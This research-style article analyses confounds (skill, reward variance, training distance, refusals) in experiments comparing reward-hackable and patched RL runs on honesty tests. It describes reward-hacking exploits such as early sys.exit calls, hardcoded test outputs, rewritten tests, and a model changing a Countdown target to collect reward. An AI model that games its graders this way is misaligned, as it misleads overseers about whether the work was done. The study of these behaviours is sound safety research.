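# Capability and reward-curve confounds in comparisons of hackable and unhackable training runs

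## The two training runs and what a difference in honesty could mean

Reward hacking occurs when a machine learning system earns a high score in training without doing the task its designers intended. Language models do this, for instance, by tricking the tests that grade their programs, and several research groups have studied whether a model that learns such tricks also behaves worse in situations unrelated to programming. In a common experiment, researchers train some copies of a model in an environment with a loophole and other copies in the same environment with the loophole closed, then give all of them the same honesty test. If the copies that could cheat score lower, that alone doesn't show that rewarded cheating selected against honest dispositions, because the loophole also changes how much the model learns, how its rewards are distributed, how far training moves it from the original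 model and how often it refuses to answer. Any of these could shift the score.

### Training with an automatic grader

In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers, a grader scores them, and a training algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The score is the reward. When the grader is a program, researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes mathematics checkers and unit tests as typical graders. A unit test runs a piece of code on a chosen input and compares the output with the expected one.

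Such graders check very little, though they look objective. A test can expose a faulty program but can't prove that a program is correct, and Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) build the experiments in *Honesty Is a Race* on this gap. One of their examples is a function for the nth term of an arithmetic progression. The correct version multiplies the common difference by n − 1, and the faulty version multiplies it by n − 2. For a first term of 1, a difference of 2 and n = 5, the correct function returns 9 and the faulty one returns 7, so a test on those numbers exposes the fault. Both versions would pass a test with a difference of 0.

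Many of these experiments use an algorithm called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). For each prompt, the model writes a group of answers, eight in Bottman and Oblomkov's runs, and the grader scores each one. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average. Training makes answers above the average more likely and answers below it less likely, in proportion to their advantage. Because answers are compared only within their group, a mediocre answer becomes more likely if the others are bad, and a good answer gains nothing if the others are equally good. When nearly all answers in a group earn the same reward, the group has reached saturation, and training on it almost stops changing the model. Jose and Stastny (2026) point out in *Shallow Beliefs* that this happens once a model cheats on almost every answer.

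An exploit is a response that earns reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. Jose and Stastny's coding environment allows two. A program can call sys.exit(0), which ends it before any test has compared an output, or it can recognise the test inputs and return the expected outputs from a built-in list. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* introduces an environment in which the model can overwrite the tests. In Bottman and Oblomkov's code task, the model has to judge whether a program is correct, and the verdict "correct" earns reward even when the program is faulty. The exploit there is a false claim, which is much closer to dishonesty than an early exit is.

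*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) defines an exploit as any patch that passes the tests but behaves differently from the reference fix, and a hackable task as one that accepts such a patch. The definition does not depend on intent, so a sincere attempt with an unnoticed bug can meet it. For the same reason, *Countdown-Code* (2026) cautions that passing the visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking.

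### One environment, two arms

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes two overlapping kinds of loophole. In the first, the scoring rule rewards the wrong behaviour, and the fix is to change what it rewards. In the second, the rule is reasonable, but a bug or missing restriction lets the model get around the task, and the fix is to repair the environment. Either fix gives two versions of the environment. The hackable arm consists of all training runs in the version with the loophole, and the unhackable arm consists of all runs in the version without it. Each run trains one copy of the model with one random seed.

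Jose and Stastny train a model on 103 programming problems, describing the possible hacks in its prompt, and train a control group on a version with every known vulnerability patched. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026) uses a "no-hack baseline" with the same reinforcement learning setup but the hacks disabled.

It is hard to close a loophole without changing anything else. Jose and Stastny deliberately make the test cases in their hackable environment wrong, so that a correct program fails and cheating is the way to earn reward. If an experimenter patched such an environment but kept the wrong tests, hardly anything in that arm would earn reward. Correcting the tests as well would change two things at once. Repairs can also introduce tests that reject correct programs. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL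 Training Environments*, 61.9% of the repair tests that language models wrote rejected the reference solution. An arm with tests like these would penalize honest solutions as well as exploits.

"Unhackable" therefore means only that the experimenter has closed the loophole under study here; others may remain. Using single attempts, the same audit found exploits in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, a coding benchmark. If the model finds a remaining loophole in the unhackable run, both runs contain rewarded cheating and the comparison loses its contrast.

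The word also has a much stricter, formal sense. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, consider a true reward, which captures what the designer wants, and a proxy reward, which training uses. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation; a language model is one. Write J₁(π) for the average proxy reward that policy π collects and J₂(π) for its average true reward. The pair of rewards is hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ with

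J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if raising it can lower the true reward, and unhackable if it can't. "Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all equally important. Suppose the robot simply cleans or skips each room. A proxy that rewards cleaning the attic and the bedroom is then unhackable, because no choice that scores better on the proxy leaves fewer rooms clean. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning both the bedroom and the kitchen.

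Almost no realistic reward passes this test once policies may randomise, so nearly every "unhackable" arm is hackable by the formal standard. We can mix the best and worst policies by choosing the best with some probability at the outset and the worst otherwise. Any other policy matches one mixture on the proxy and one mixture on the true reward. If the two mixtures differ, a mixture halfway between them beats that policy on one reward and loses to it on the other, which makes the pair hackable. An unhackable pair must therefore rank all policies identically, unless one of the rewards is constant. Skalse and colleagues prove the same result for policies that cannot commit to a choice at the outset. Nontrivial unhackable pairs do exist for finite sets of policies, but this is little help because training moves a language model through a continuous range of probabilities.

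Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability does not guarantee hacking, and some runs in the hackable arm may never discover the exploit. Counting exploits also requires care. *Countdown-Code* computes its hacking rate only among answers that pass the visible tests, because a model too weak to pass any would otherwise appear never to cheat.

### Lies, errors and refusals

An honesty test must separate what a model asserts from what it believes. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares a model's answers with and without pressure to lie. One prompt puts the model in a situation that rewards a false statement, such as drafting a press release. Neutral prompts ask about the same fact three times, and for yes-or-no facts two further questions test whether the answers are consistent. If they are, the researchers treat the neutral answer as the model's belief. A second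 language model then extracts the claim from each response, and a program compares the claims.

Suppose the fact is the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A model that gives 11.4% when asked neutrally and "below 5%" under pressure has told a lie: its statement contradicts what it gives as true under no pressure. A model that says 9% both times has made an error, and an honest one. A model that declines to give a figure under pressure has refused, and has asserted nothing. (Ren and colleagues' definition of a lie also requires an intent to mislead, which they build into the scenarios and do not check case by case.)

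A single number can mix all three. Many tests of truthfulness count correct statements, so an error lowers the score as much as a lie, and a model that knows more looks more honest. Ren and colleagues avoid this by defining honesty as one minus the share of examples on which the model lies. They record evasions separately and don't count them as lies, so a model can raise its score by refusing. Suppose two models both lie a quarter of the time when they commit to an answer. If one commits on 80 of 100 questions and the other on 60, they tell 20 and 15 lies and score 80% and 85%, a difference that comes entirely from refusals. Bottman and Oblomkov, by contrast, define honesty in their experiment on school mathematics as the share of problems the model answers, so each "I don't know" lowers the score.

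### The loophole as cause, and the unknown route

The two-arm design is strong because the experimenter assigns the loophole, so nothing about a particular run influences which version of the environment it gets. With enough runs in each arm, chance differences between runs average out. Any average difference in honesty that remains is an effect of everything the experimenter changed to close the loophole. A comparison with the untrained starting model would not support this inference, because reinforcement learning can alter behaviour even without a loophole. For example, one of Golechha and colleagues' no-hack baselines drifted slightly toward misalignment.

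Having enough runs means training the model enough times; asking one trained model thousands of test questions is no substitute. Jose and Stastny note that pooling questions across runs can understate how much the runs differ, and they repeat their analysis with one score per run. They use a permutation test, which counts how many ways of relabelling the runs would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one. Nine runs can be split into groups of four and five in 126 ways, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/126, or about 0.008. With two runs in each arm there are only six splits, and a two-sided test can't give a p-value below one third.

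The inference also depends on keeping every run in its assigned group. If a researcher drops the hackable runs that never learned to cheat, random assignment no longer makes the groups comparable, because the runs that found the exploit may differ from the rest in skill or learning speed.

Even a perfect experiment of this kind would not show how the loophole lowered the honesty score. Under the value-selection hypothesis, the model samples some honest attempts and some exploits, and GRPO makes the exploits more likely at the expense of the honest attempts because exploits earn reward more reliably. This weakens the dispositions behind the honest attempts, and the weakening then spreads from the coding exercise to whatever in the model produces candid answers elsewhere. That spread is the speculative step, particularly when the exploit is an early exit and the honesty test concerns poverty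 statistics. Jose and Stastny suppose that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, already links reward hacking with bad conduct in general, so reinforcing one also reinforces the other. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model learns to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, a habit that could carry over to other settings.

Four other routes could lead from the same loophole to the same lower score:

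- Skill. A model that earns its reward by ending programs early gets little reinforcement for solving problems. Its honest solve rate, the share of tasks it solves correctly when no exploit can count as success, falls behind that of the unhackable arm. It then makes more errors, which some tests record as dishonesty.
- Reward variance. GRPO learns only from differences within a group. A rare exploit among failures stands out sharply, while a group made up entirely of exploits gives no signal. On hard problems an unhackable run may see mostly uniform failure. The two arms therefore receive learning signals of different strength at different times, and strong updates may disturb behaviour unrelated to the task.
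- Effective training. Equal numbers of training steps need not change two models equally. The KL distance measures how far a trained model's output probabilities have moved from those of its starting model. A model that has moved further may have lost more of the honesty instilled by earlier training, whatever it was learning at the time.
- Refusals. One environment may leave the model more willing to commit to an answer than the other, which changes how many chances it has to lie.

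These routes reinforce one another. A model with low skill produces groups in which every attempt fails, and such uniform groups produce weak updates, so the model stays close to where it started.

Skill, reward variance, effective training and refusals are mediators, meaning that the loophole affects them and they in turn affect the score. They are not confounders in the strict sense, because a confounder is a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, and assigning the loophole by experiment rules such causes out. They are called confounds here because they confuse the interpretation. If the loophole changes the score through one of them, that real effect can be mistaken for evidence of value selection. Adjusting for a mediator can also introduce a bias that the original comparison did not have.

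### What each explanation predicts

The explanations part ways when an experimenter changes one link and leaves the others alone.

| Explanation | The gap should vanish when | A gap should appear or persist when |
|---|---|---|
| Value selection | exploits are available but earn no reward | the arms have equal skill, equal training and equal refusal rates |
| Skill | both arms have the same honest solve rate | solve rates differ, even with no exploit in either arm |
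| Reward variance | rewards spread equally within groups in both arms | the spread differs, even with no exploit |
| Effective training | both arms end equally far from the starting model | the distances differ, even with no exploit |
| Refusals | the test compares lying only where both models commit to an answer | refusal rates differ, even with the same tendency to lie |

In an environment with exploits that are available but unrewarded, the prompt would still describe the hacks and a program could still exit early, but the grader would give no reward for it. If honesty fell there as much as in the hackable arm, rewarding the hacks could not be the cause, and the likely causes would be the hints in the prompt or mere exposure to the idea of cheating. If honesty did not fall, the result would be less conclusive. Reward would again go to solving the problems, so skill, reward variance and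 the amount of training may all return to the levels of the unhackable arm, and both value selection and its rival explanations could account for the missing gap. The prediction that distinguishes them is about the honesty gap at equal skill, training and refusals. Several causes can operate in the same run, so the gap may close only partly. If it shrank from ten points to four at equal skill, value selection could explain at most those four.

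## A model that learned less can look less honest

Some honesty tests ask a model to report on its own work. Suppose two models each write programs for 100 tasks and always add "my code passes". One solves 15 tasks and makes 85 false claims, while the other solves 30 and makes 70. Their false-claim rates differ by 15 percentage points only because one model solves more tasks. If the weaker model came from the hackable arm and the stronger one from the unhackable arm, rewarded cheating would appear to have made the model less honest.

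The rate of false claims is a product of two quantities. Let s be the honest solve rate, and let c be the share of failed tasks on which the model claims success anyway. Then

false-claim rate = c × (1 − s).

In the example, c equals 1 for both models and only s differs. A difference in skill can even reverse the honesty ranking. A model that solves 15% of tasks and admits a tenth of its failures makes false claims on 0.9 × 85% = 76.5% of tasks. A model that solves 30% and never admits a failure makes false claims on only 70%, so it looks more honest.

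Counting false claims only among failed tasks gives c and removes this arithmetic effect. But the models fail on different tasks, and the weaker one's failures include easier tasks, where a mistake may be easier to notice. Also, c doesn't show whether a model knew that its code was wrong, so it can include honest errors as well as lies.

### Why the hackable arm may learn less

The reward in *SimHack* (2026) shows how an exploit can stop a model from learning the real task. Its two environments use programming problems from LeetCode. A program earns 0.5 for compiling and another 3 for passing either the full tests or the weaker check that the loophole exposes. A correct solution and a working exploit therefore both earn 3.5, so the reward never favours the correct solution.

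GRPO turns this tie into slower learning. Take a group of eight answers with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. If one answer is correct and seven fail, the average is 0.125 and the correct answer has an advantage of 0.875. Now suppose five of the failures become exploits. The average rises to 0.75 and the advantage of the correct answer drops to 0.25. If all seven become exploits, the advantage is zero. Meanwhile the exploits take up attempts that might have produced correct solutions. (Which of the two a model reinforces first depends partly on the skill it starts with.)

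### Scoring every answer twice

The reward curve can't show any of this, because it rises whether the model solves tasks or exploits the grader. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) writes the share of correct answers as p(1 − q), where p is the share of answers the grader accepts and q is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If p rises from 0.4 to 0.9 while q rises from 0.25 to 0.8, the reward more than doubles but correctness falls from 30% to 18%. The paper also constructs three histories of correctness that fit the same training record. An experimenter who logs only the grader's verdicts therefore cannot recover s afterwards.

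The remedy is to score each answer a second time with a stricter grader and keep that score out of training. *Countdown-Code* does this with an arithmetic game in which the model must write an expression that reaches a target using each of a few given numbers once. The model can edit both the solution file and the test file, and it returns both. The proxy reward is 1 if the returned solution passes the returned test. The true reward is 1 if the expression solves the original problem. The researchers train on the proxy reward and a small reward for correct formatting, and only log the true reward.

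In one recorded answer, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. It found no solution, changed the target to 175 and submitted 96 + 83 + 6 − 10. The answer received a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0.

*Investigating reward hacking* (undated), from the research group EleutherAI, applies the same idea to ordinary programming. Its testbed contains about 750 problems and 26 kinds of exploit. Each kind has its own insecure grader, and one secure grader serves as the reference. The testbed measures exploitation as the insecure grader's reward minus the secure grader's. This difference overstates exploitation when the insecure grader tests too little, and EleutherAI reports that honest but buggy code produced many of the apparent exploits in its example run.

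### Whether skill fell, stalled or rose

*Countdown-Code* first trained eight open models by reinforcement learning alone. Only Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B learned to exploit the test, and their true reward levelled off as the exploits appeared. The other six got better at the real task, although they could have used the same loophole.

In a second experiment, the models first learned from about 15,600 worked examples written by OpenAI's o4-mini, of which 1.2% contained exploits. During the reinforcement learning that followed, the exploit rates of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B peaked at 80–90%, while their true reward fell. Llama-3.1-8B hardly ever used the exploit. In the final evaluation, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct exploited the test in 96.3% of its answers, so at most about 4% could be correct solutions. When the researchers removed the exploits from the examples and repeated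 the same reinforcement learning, exploitation stayed near zero and true reward reached about 0.78.

Both of those Qwen2.5-7B runs trained with the loophole open, so by assignment both belong to the hackable arm. The large difference in true reward came from whether the model used the loophole. An average over a hackable arm can therefore mix runs that learned the task with runs that hardly practised it. A low exploit rate doesn't guarantee skill either. With a strict instruction not to touch the test, exploitation stayed below 20%, but true reward fell to zero.

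A falling true reward does not prove that a model has lost the ability to solve the task. A model that rewrites the test and leaves the expression blank hasn't tried to solve it, and might still succeed if the loophole were gone. Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) check this in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* by training Qwen3-8B in the Countdown-Code environment and then testing it on a version without editable files, where these exploits are impossible. After ordinary training with the loophole, the model's solve rate on this clean version was far below that of the starting model. Unused ability can't explain that drop, but two of the three runs had collapsed, so the average may reflect unstable training more than a gradual loss of ability from lack of practice.

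The same experiments show that a model can still learn the task in a hackable environment. Ward and colleagues' method confines what the model learns from detected exploits to a set of added parameters, which they delete after training. After the deletion, the model solved about 16 percentage points more of the clean problems than the starting model.

A skill gap between two arms can also appear when neither model gets worse. In *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents*, Lu, Mao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B twice from the same starting point, once with loopholes left in place and once with an automatic procedure that repaired each loophole soon after the model exploited it. On 120 new tasks, the starting model succeeded in 9.06% of attempts, compared with 9.48% after the run with loopholes and 19.69% after the repaired run. If both trained models always claimed success, their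 claims would be false in 90.5% and 80.3% of attempts, respectively, so a ten-point gap in false claims can arise without any difference in honesty.

Lu and colleagues' test tasks still contained loopholes, and the first model exploited most of them, so 9.48% may understate what that model could do. The uncertainty intervals come from resampling the tasks, so they don't cover variation between training runs.

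*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) found both a decline and a missed gain in the true score. The model's task is to explain why an access-control policy allows or blocks a request, and a program can compute exactly which features of the request mattered. A flawed grader checks only whether the features the model cites are sufficient for the decision, so the model can add irrelevant ones without penalty. Under this grader, the reward in the final test was 0.940, while the true score had dropped from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact score raised the true score to 0.871, the mean of two runs. About two thirds of the final 0.204 difference was improvement that training with the flawed grader failed to produce, and one third was a real loss.

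A model's skill can also rise and then fall during training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models on medical questions, using a language model to check each answer against a list of criteria. On an outside medical benchmark, the run with the weaker grader peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The run with the stronger grader was still improving at its last checkpoint. The two runs would therefore differ less in skill at step 200 than at the end.

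EleutherAI saw skill rise while exploitation spread slowly. In its example run, the gap between the two graders grew about five times more slowly than the reward. If that reward came from the insecure grader, the secure grader's reward rose roughly four fifths as much. The Qwen3 models in these experiments rarely learned to exploit anything unless prompted to, so the run provides little evidence about training in which exploits become dominant.

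Thus, skill usually stalled or fell when the model exploited the loophole heavily, but not when the loophole was merely open. The experimenter has to measure whether skill differs between two particular arms, preferably on tasks without a loophole.

### Telling a lie from an error

Even a perfect measure of skill doesn't show whether a false claim was a lie. The MASK benchmark compares a model's neutral answers with its answers under pressure, and the same method would work on the opening example. The experimenter would ask each model, with nothing at stake, whether a given program is correct. If the weaker model answers yes for all 85 of its faulty programs, its original claims were errors, but if it answers no for 40 of them, its claims about those 40 were lies.

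This depends on the belief being stable. For yes-or-no facts, Ren and colleagues require five neutral answers to agree. Suppose a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly 90% of the time, each answer is independent, and pressure has no effect. All five neutral answers are correct with probability 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59. In a tenth of those cases, the answer under pressure is wrong by chance, so the test records a lie on about 6% of such questions. For a model that answers correctly 99% of the time, the figure is about 1%. The less certain model therefore looks about five percentage points less honest, even though pressure affected neither model's answers.

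Real answers to repeated questions aren't independent, so these figures only illustrate the direction of the error. An experimenter can estimate its size by replacing the pressure prompt with another neutral question and counting how often the answer changes.

A model that has no belief creates the opposite bias. When the model's neutral answers conflict, or it doesn't know the answer, Ren and colleagues record "no belief" and no lie but still count the question in the total, so ignorance raises the honesty score. The smallest Llama model they tested, with one billion parameters, lied on 13.1% of the examples and Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6%, which gives the Llama model the better score, 86.9% against 73.4%. But the Llama model made an explicitly honest statement on only 13.9% of the examples, against 47.6% for Claude. On the other 73%, the Llama model evaded the question or had no consistent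 belief.

Lower skill can raise or lower an honesty score. On a test that counts false claims about code, a hackable arm that learned less will look less honest. On MASK, the same arm may look more honest because it has fewer beliefs to contradict, or less honest because its beliefs are less stable. If the hackable arm has fewer beliefs and still scores lower on MASK, the missing beliefs cannot explain the lower score.

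Training may also change the neutral answer. Bottman and Oblomkov's code task rewards the verdict "correct" even for faulty programs. A model that learns to give this verdict everywhere will also give it when asked neutrally, so comparing the two answers would classify its wrong verdict as an honest error. Belief elicitation can't distinguish this from a real loss of skill at finding faults. Testing the model on an unrelated task that needs the same skill, such as predicting what the program will output, would help.

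### How honesty scores vary with capability

Results from 2025 and 2026 do not show honesty scores rising steadily with capability, so experimenters cannot use them to estimate how much of a gap to expect from lower skill alone. Ren and colleagues compared 27 models and found that those trained with more computing power tended to know more and lie more often. They measured this with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings and runs from −1 to 1. The correlation with computing power was 0.87 for accuracy and −0.60 for honesty.

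Part of that negative correlation comes from cases where small models had no belief to contradict. When Ren and colleagues excluded those cases, the correlation weakened, and it disappeared on a stricter measure that counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten attempts. This makes it less clear whether larger models are more inclined to lie or just have more beliefs to contradict.

*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) reports that Llama-3.1-70B was more accurate than Llama-3.1-8B (72.88% against 64.38%), but that their honesty scores were nearly identical at about 56%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 86.46% on accuracy and 68.99% on honesty.

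Other tests point the opposite way. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) looks for deception on harmless prompts that give no reason to lie, and finds that it is generally lower in larger and newer models. One exception is GPT-4.1, which had a higher score for deceptive intention than the older GPT-4o. In *From Values to Benchmarks* (2026), which evaluates models for use by the Dutch government, factual accuracy and honesty had a weak positive relation overall, but GPT-5 had the highest factuality score (0.76) and the lowest honesty score (0.14). GPT-4o scored 0.43 on honesty.

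These studies define honesty differently, which may account for much of the disagreement. They also compare finished models that developers trained in different ways, so a correlation across them doesn't establish what happens when a given model gets less coding practice. To find out, the experimenter needs unhackable runs that differ in skill, tested with the same honesty questions as the hackable runs.

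### Questions whose answers both models know

If lower skill explains the honesty gap by leaving one model ignorant or uncertain, the gap should disappear on questions whose answers both models know. One group of MASK scenarios can test this, because the system prompt privately gives the model the facts while the situation encourages it to tell the user something else. For example, the prompt might say that a product failed a safety test, and a customer then asks whether the product is safe. The facts a model learned in training hardly matter here, provided it can read the prompt, and a neutral question will show whether it can.

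For facts that a model must recall, the experimenter can choose questions that the starting model answered correctly and consistently, then check that both trained models still do. Choosing only by the trained models' answers would mean that training determines which questions enter the comparison. The same approach works for claims about code. Both models receive a short faulty program, such as the arithmetic progression that uses n − 2, and both must identify the fault when asked neutrally. The experimenter then puts them in a situation where they benefit from calling the program correct.

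Suppose the hackable arm lies on 30% of all questions and the unhackable arm on 20%. If the rates on the shared known questions are 29% and 20%, missing knowledge explains almost none of the gap. If both are 20%, missing knowledge probably explains it. If both are close to zero, the result is uninformative, because the known questions may have been too easy to elicit lies from either model. Skill can also affect the lying rate in ways that knowing the answer doesn't capture. For example, a more capable model may be better at recognising a test. This is a reason to match the arms on overall honest solve rate as well.

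## How skill decides whether a reward teaches bluffing

Skill can also affect honesty during training, because it helps determine whether honest answers or exploits earn more reward. Bottman and Oblomkov built their experiments around this effect. Their models choose between a claim that earns a fixed reward without any check and an honest verdict that earns a reward only if the evidence for it is valid. The less often a model can produce valid evidence, the more the unchecked claim earns relative to the honest verdict.

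### Two ways to earn reward

In the code task, the model judges short Python functions from MBPP, a collection of programming exercises. Half are reference solutions, and half are copies with a fault introduced in one place, like the arithmetic progression that multiplies by n − 2. The model can answer "correct" without justification, or it can answer "buggy" and supply a counterexample, a single call on which the function fails. A checker runs that call on the function and the reference solution, and accepts the counterexample if the reference works and the function returns something different, crashes or times out.

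The verdict "correct" always earns b, which is 0.3 in this task. The verdict "buggy" earns r if the checker accepts the counterexample and nothing otherwise. Answering "correct" on a faulty program is therefore an exploit, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a bluff. Hidden tests could have exposed it, but the researchers left them out of the reward so that each faulty program would represent one whose fault the available tests miss.

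An attempt is an honest verdict with its evidence, and p is the share of attempts that the checker accepts. An attempt earns pr on average, and a bluff earns b. Because p is calculated only over attempts, it measures how well a model can demonstrate a fault, not how often it reports one. The honest solve rate on faulty programs is p times the share of answers that are attempts.

Most of the experiments use Datalog, a simple logic language, as a controlled substitute for code. The model receives facts, rules and a goal, and has to say whether the goal follows. If A and B are given, A and B together imply C, and C implies D, then D is derivable. If the last rule requires F instead of C, and nothing yields F, then D is underivable. A proof shows that a goal is derivable, and a complete list of everything that does follow shows that it is underivable. The model bluffs when it calls an underivable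 goal derivable. The reward is 1 for a valid proof, b = 0.6 for claiming "derivable" without one, r for "underivable" with a valid list, and 0 for "underivable" with an invalid list.

Because the checker can certify both verdicts in Datalog, the researchers could also close the loophole by setting b to zero and giving a reward of 1 for any valid certificate. Honesty, the share of underivable goals that the model calls underivable, stayed between 90% and 99.5% in runs with this reward. These runs also raised p from 0.77 to 0.86 on problems with proofs two levels deep, and from 0.66 to 0.77 at three levels. Bottman and Oblomkov call this extra training sharpening and use the sharpened models to test how skill changes the effect of a reward.

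Their third task is school mathematics, where "I don't know" takes the place of the bluff. A correct answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer earns −λ. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged, since the group's average rises by the same amount. "I don't know" then earns the sure reward b = λ, and a correct answer earns r = 1 + λ.

### The threshold

Consider a GRPO group of n answers about one faulty program, of which k are bluffs and n − k are attempts. The expected average reward is [kb + (n − k)pr]/n. Subtracting it from the expected reward of each kind of answer gives the expected advantages:

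bluff: (n − k)/n × (b − pr)

attempt: k/n × (pr − b).

The number of bluffs affects the size of these advantages but not their sign. If b is larger than pr, every group that contains both kinds of answer favours the bluff on average, and if pr is larger, every such group favours the attempt. Honesty should therefore survive when

pr/b > 1.

Chow derived this comparison in 1970 for a classifier that can answer or abstain. The new point here is that an experimenter can measure p before training and use it to predict which behaviour the reward will reinforce.

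Suppose a bluff's reward b is 0.6 and a successful attempt's reward r is 0.72, so r/b is 1.2. The model trained on two-level proofs succeeds with probability p = 0.77, so an attempt's average reward is 0.554 and pr/b is 0.92. In a group of two bluffs and six attempts, the expected advantage is +0.034 for a bluff and −0.011 for an attempt. After sharpening, p is 0.86, an attempt's average reward is 0.619, and pr/b is 1.03. In the same group, the expected advantage is now −0.014 for a bluff and +0.005 for an attempt. With the same rewards, exploit and algorithm, training therefore discourages honest attempts in the less skilled model and reinforces them in the more skilled one.

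The clearest test of this reversal used three-level proofs and r/b ≈ 1.39. The original model had pr/b = 0.92 and the sharpened model had 1.07, and they began with similar honesty rates of 94.2% and 96.5%. Bottman and Oblomkov count a run as surviving if it ends at least 60% honest and as collapsed if it ends at 20% or less. All three of the sharpened model's runs survived, and none of the original model's three did. Sharpening had also made the model's verdicts on derivable goals more settled, so skill wasn't the only difference between the models.

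The researchers tried several reward ratios in seven conditions. For each condition, the table gives the highest pr/b at which every run collapsed and the lowest at which every run survived, with p measured before training.

| Condition | p | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
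| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | none | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| School mathematics | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse in any condition. The evidence for a threshold near 1 is limited, though, because several of the intervals are wide and most of their endpoints rest on a single run. In two conditions, runs with ratios slightly below 1 also did not end in collapse. In one of these, school mathematics, the model still answered 94% of problems at a ratio of 0.94. At 0.78, it answered "I don't know" to at least 99% of problems, including every problem it had solved in all eight attempts before training.

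Four other papers report related results. In *Multi-Reward Hacking*, Li, Woo and colleagues (2026) prove for a simplified one-step task that when two rewards are equal, GRPO settles on the one the model earns more reliably, even if it initially favours the other. In their experiments, on models with up to 30 billion parameters, a weight on the easier reward that was safe at one model size failed at another, which would make sense if the safe reward level depends on skill. In *Rate or Fate?*, Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) derive a similar rule for graders that make mistakes. Learning reverses when the grader accepts wrong answers more often than right ones. Their experiments keep the grader's error rates fixed, whereas in Bottman and Oblomkov's the success rate of honest answers changes as the model learns. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026)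 observed that a model could learn a useful policy when the reward for a safe fallback was lower than the model's success rate. In *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used the direction of GRPO's initial push to predict whether an auditing scheme would suppress hacking, and were right in 33 of 39 runs.

### Why honesty can fall before it rises

The simple rule considers only faulty programs, but the model also trains on correct ones. There the verdict "correct" is right and earns b, while "buggy" earns nothing. Training on these programs makes "correct" more likely, and some of this change carries over to faulty programs. When Bottman and Oblomkov include it, the condition for a training step to increase honesty becomes

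p̃r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s × (Wₒc)/(Wₜb).

For the code task, the symbols mean the following:

- p̃ is the success rate of attempts, averaged over the faulty programs with more weight on those where the model's verdict varies. If the model says "buggy" with probability h, the program has weight h(1 − h). The weight is 0.25 when the verdict is a coin flip, 0.09 when h = 0.9, and zero when the model always gives the same verdict.
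- Wₜ is the sum of these weights over the faulty programs, and Wₒ is the sum over the correct ones. They measure how much the verdicts in each class can still change.
- c is how much more the right verdict earns than the wrong one on a correct program. In the code task it equals b.
- s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a faulty one, compared with an update on another faulty program. It is zero if the two classes don't affect each other and one if the model treats every program alike. The researchers estimate it from gradients, the directions in which individual examples push the model's parameters.

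κ is thus the extra margin that honesty needs in order to rise from the first step. For the Qwen coder, s was 0.89 and Wₒ/Wₜ was 1.04, which gives κ ≈ 0.92. Because p̃ was lower than p (0.67 against 0.735), the corresponding threshold for pr/b is about 2.1. The derivation assumes small steps and replaces the effects between individual programs with averages, so it predicts the direction of a step better than the timing of a whole run.

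As the model becomes consistent on correct programs, Wₒ shrinks and κ falls with it. A run whose pr/b starts between 1 and 1 + κ should become less honest at first and recover later. Honesty here is the share of faulty programs that the model called buggy. At pr/b = 1.25, the Qwen coder's honesty fell from 66% to 26% within ten steps and to zero by step 30, then recovered to 39% by the end of training at step 100. Phi-3.5-mini fell from 65% to 7%, then rose to 49% after 200 steps. On two-level Datalog, the dip was much smaller. At ratios of 1.07 and 1.25, honesty fell from 99% to 84–94%, then rose to 94–98%.

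To test this explanation, the researchers removed the correct programs from the coder's training set, which sets κ to zero. Honesty then rose from the start, to 92% at step 10 and 100% at step 20, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program buggy. This was a single run, but the contrast with the ordinary run is large. A researcher who tested honesty only at step 30 could therefore mistake a temporary effect of the training mixture for the final effect of the reward.

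Setting the reward for "buggy" too high causes a similar problem. When the training signal from faulty programs is strong enough, it carries over to correct programs and outweighs their own signal. The measured gradients place the ceiling on pr/b at about 2.2 for both code models. At a ratio of 2, the models called 79% and 78% of correct programs correct, about the same as before training. At a ratio of 3, those shares fell to 45% and 52%, while honesty on faulty programs was 93% and 87%. The honesty score doesn't count correct programs called buggy as errors, so a model that called everything buggy would score 100%. The experiment tested only two ratios, with one run at each, so it is better evidence that a ceiling exists than of exactly where it lies.

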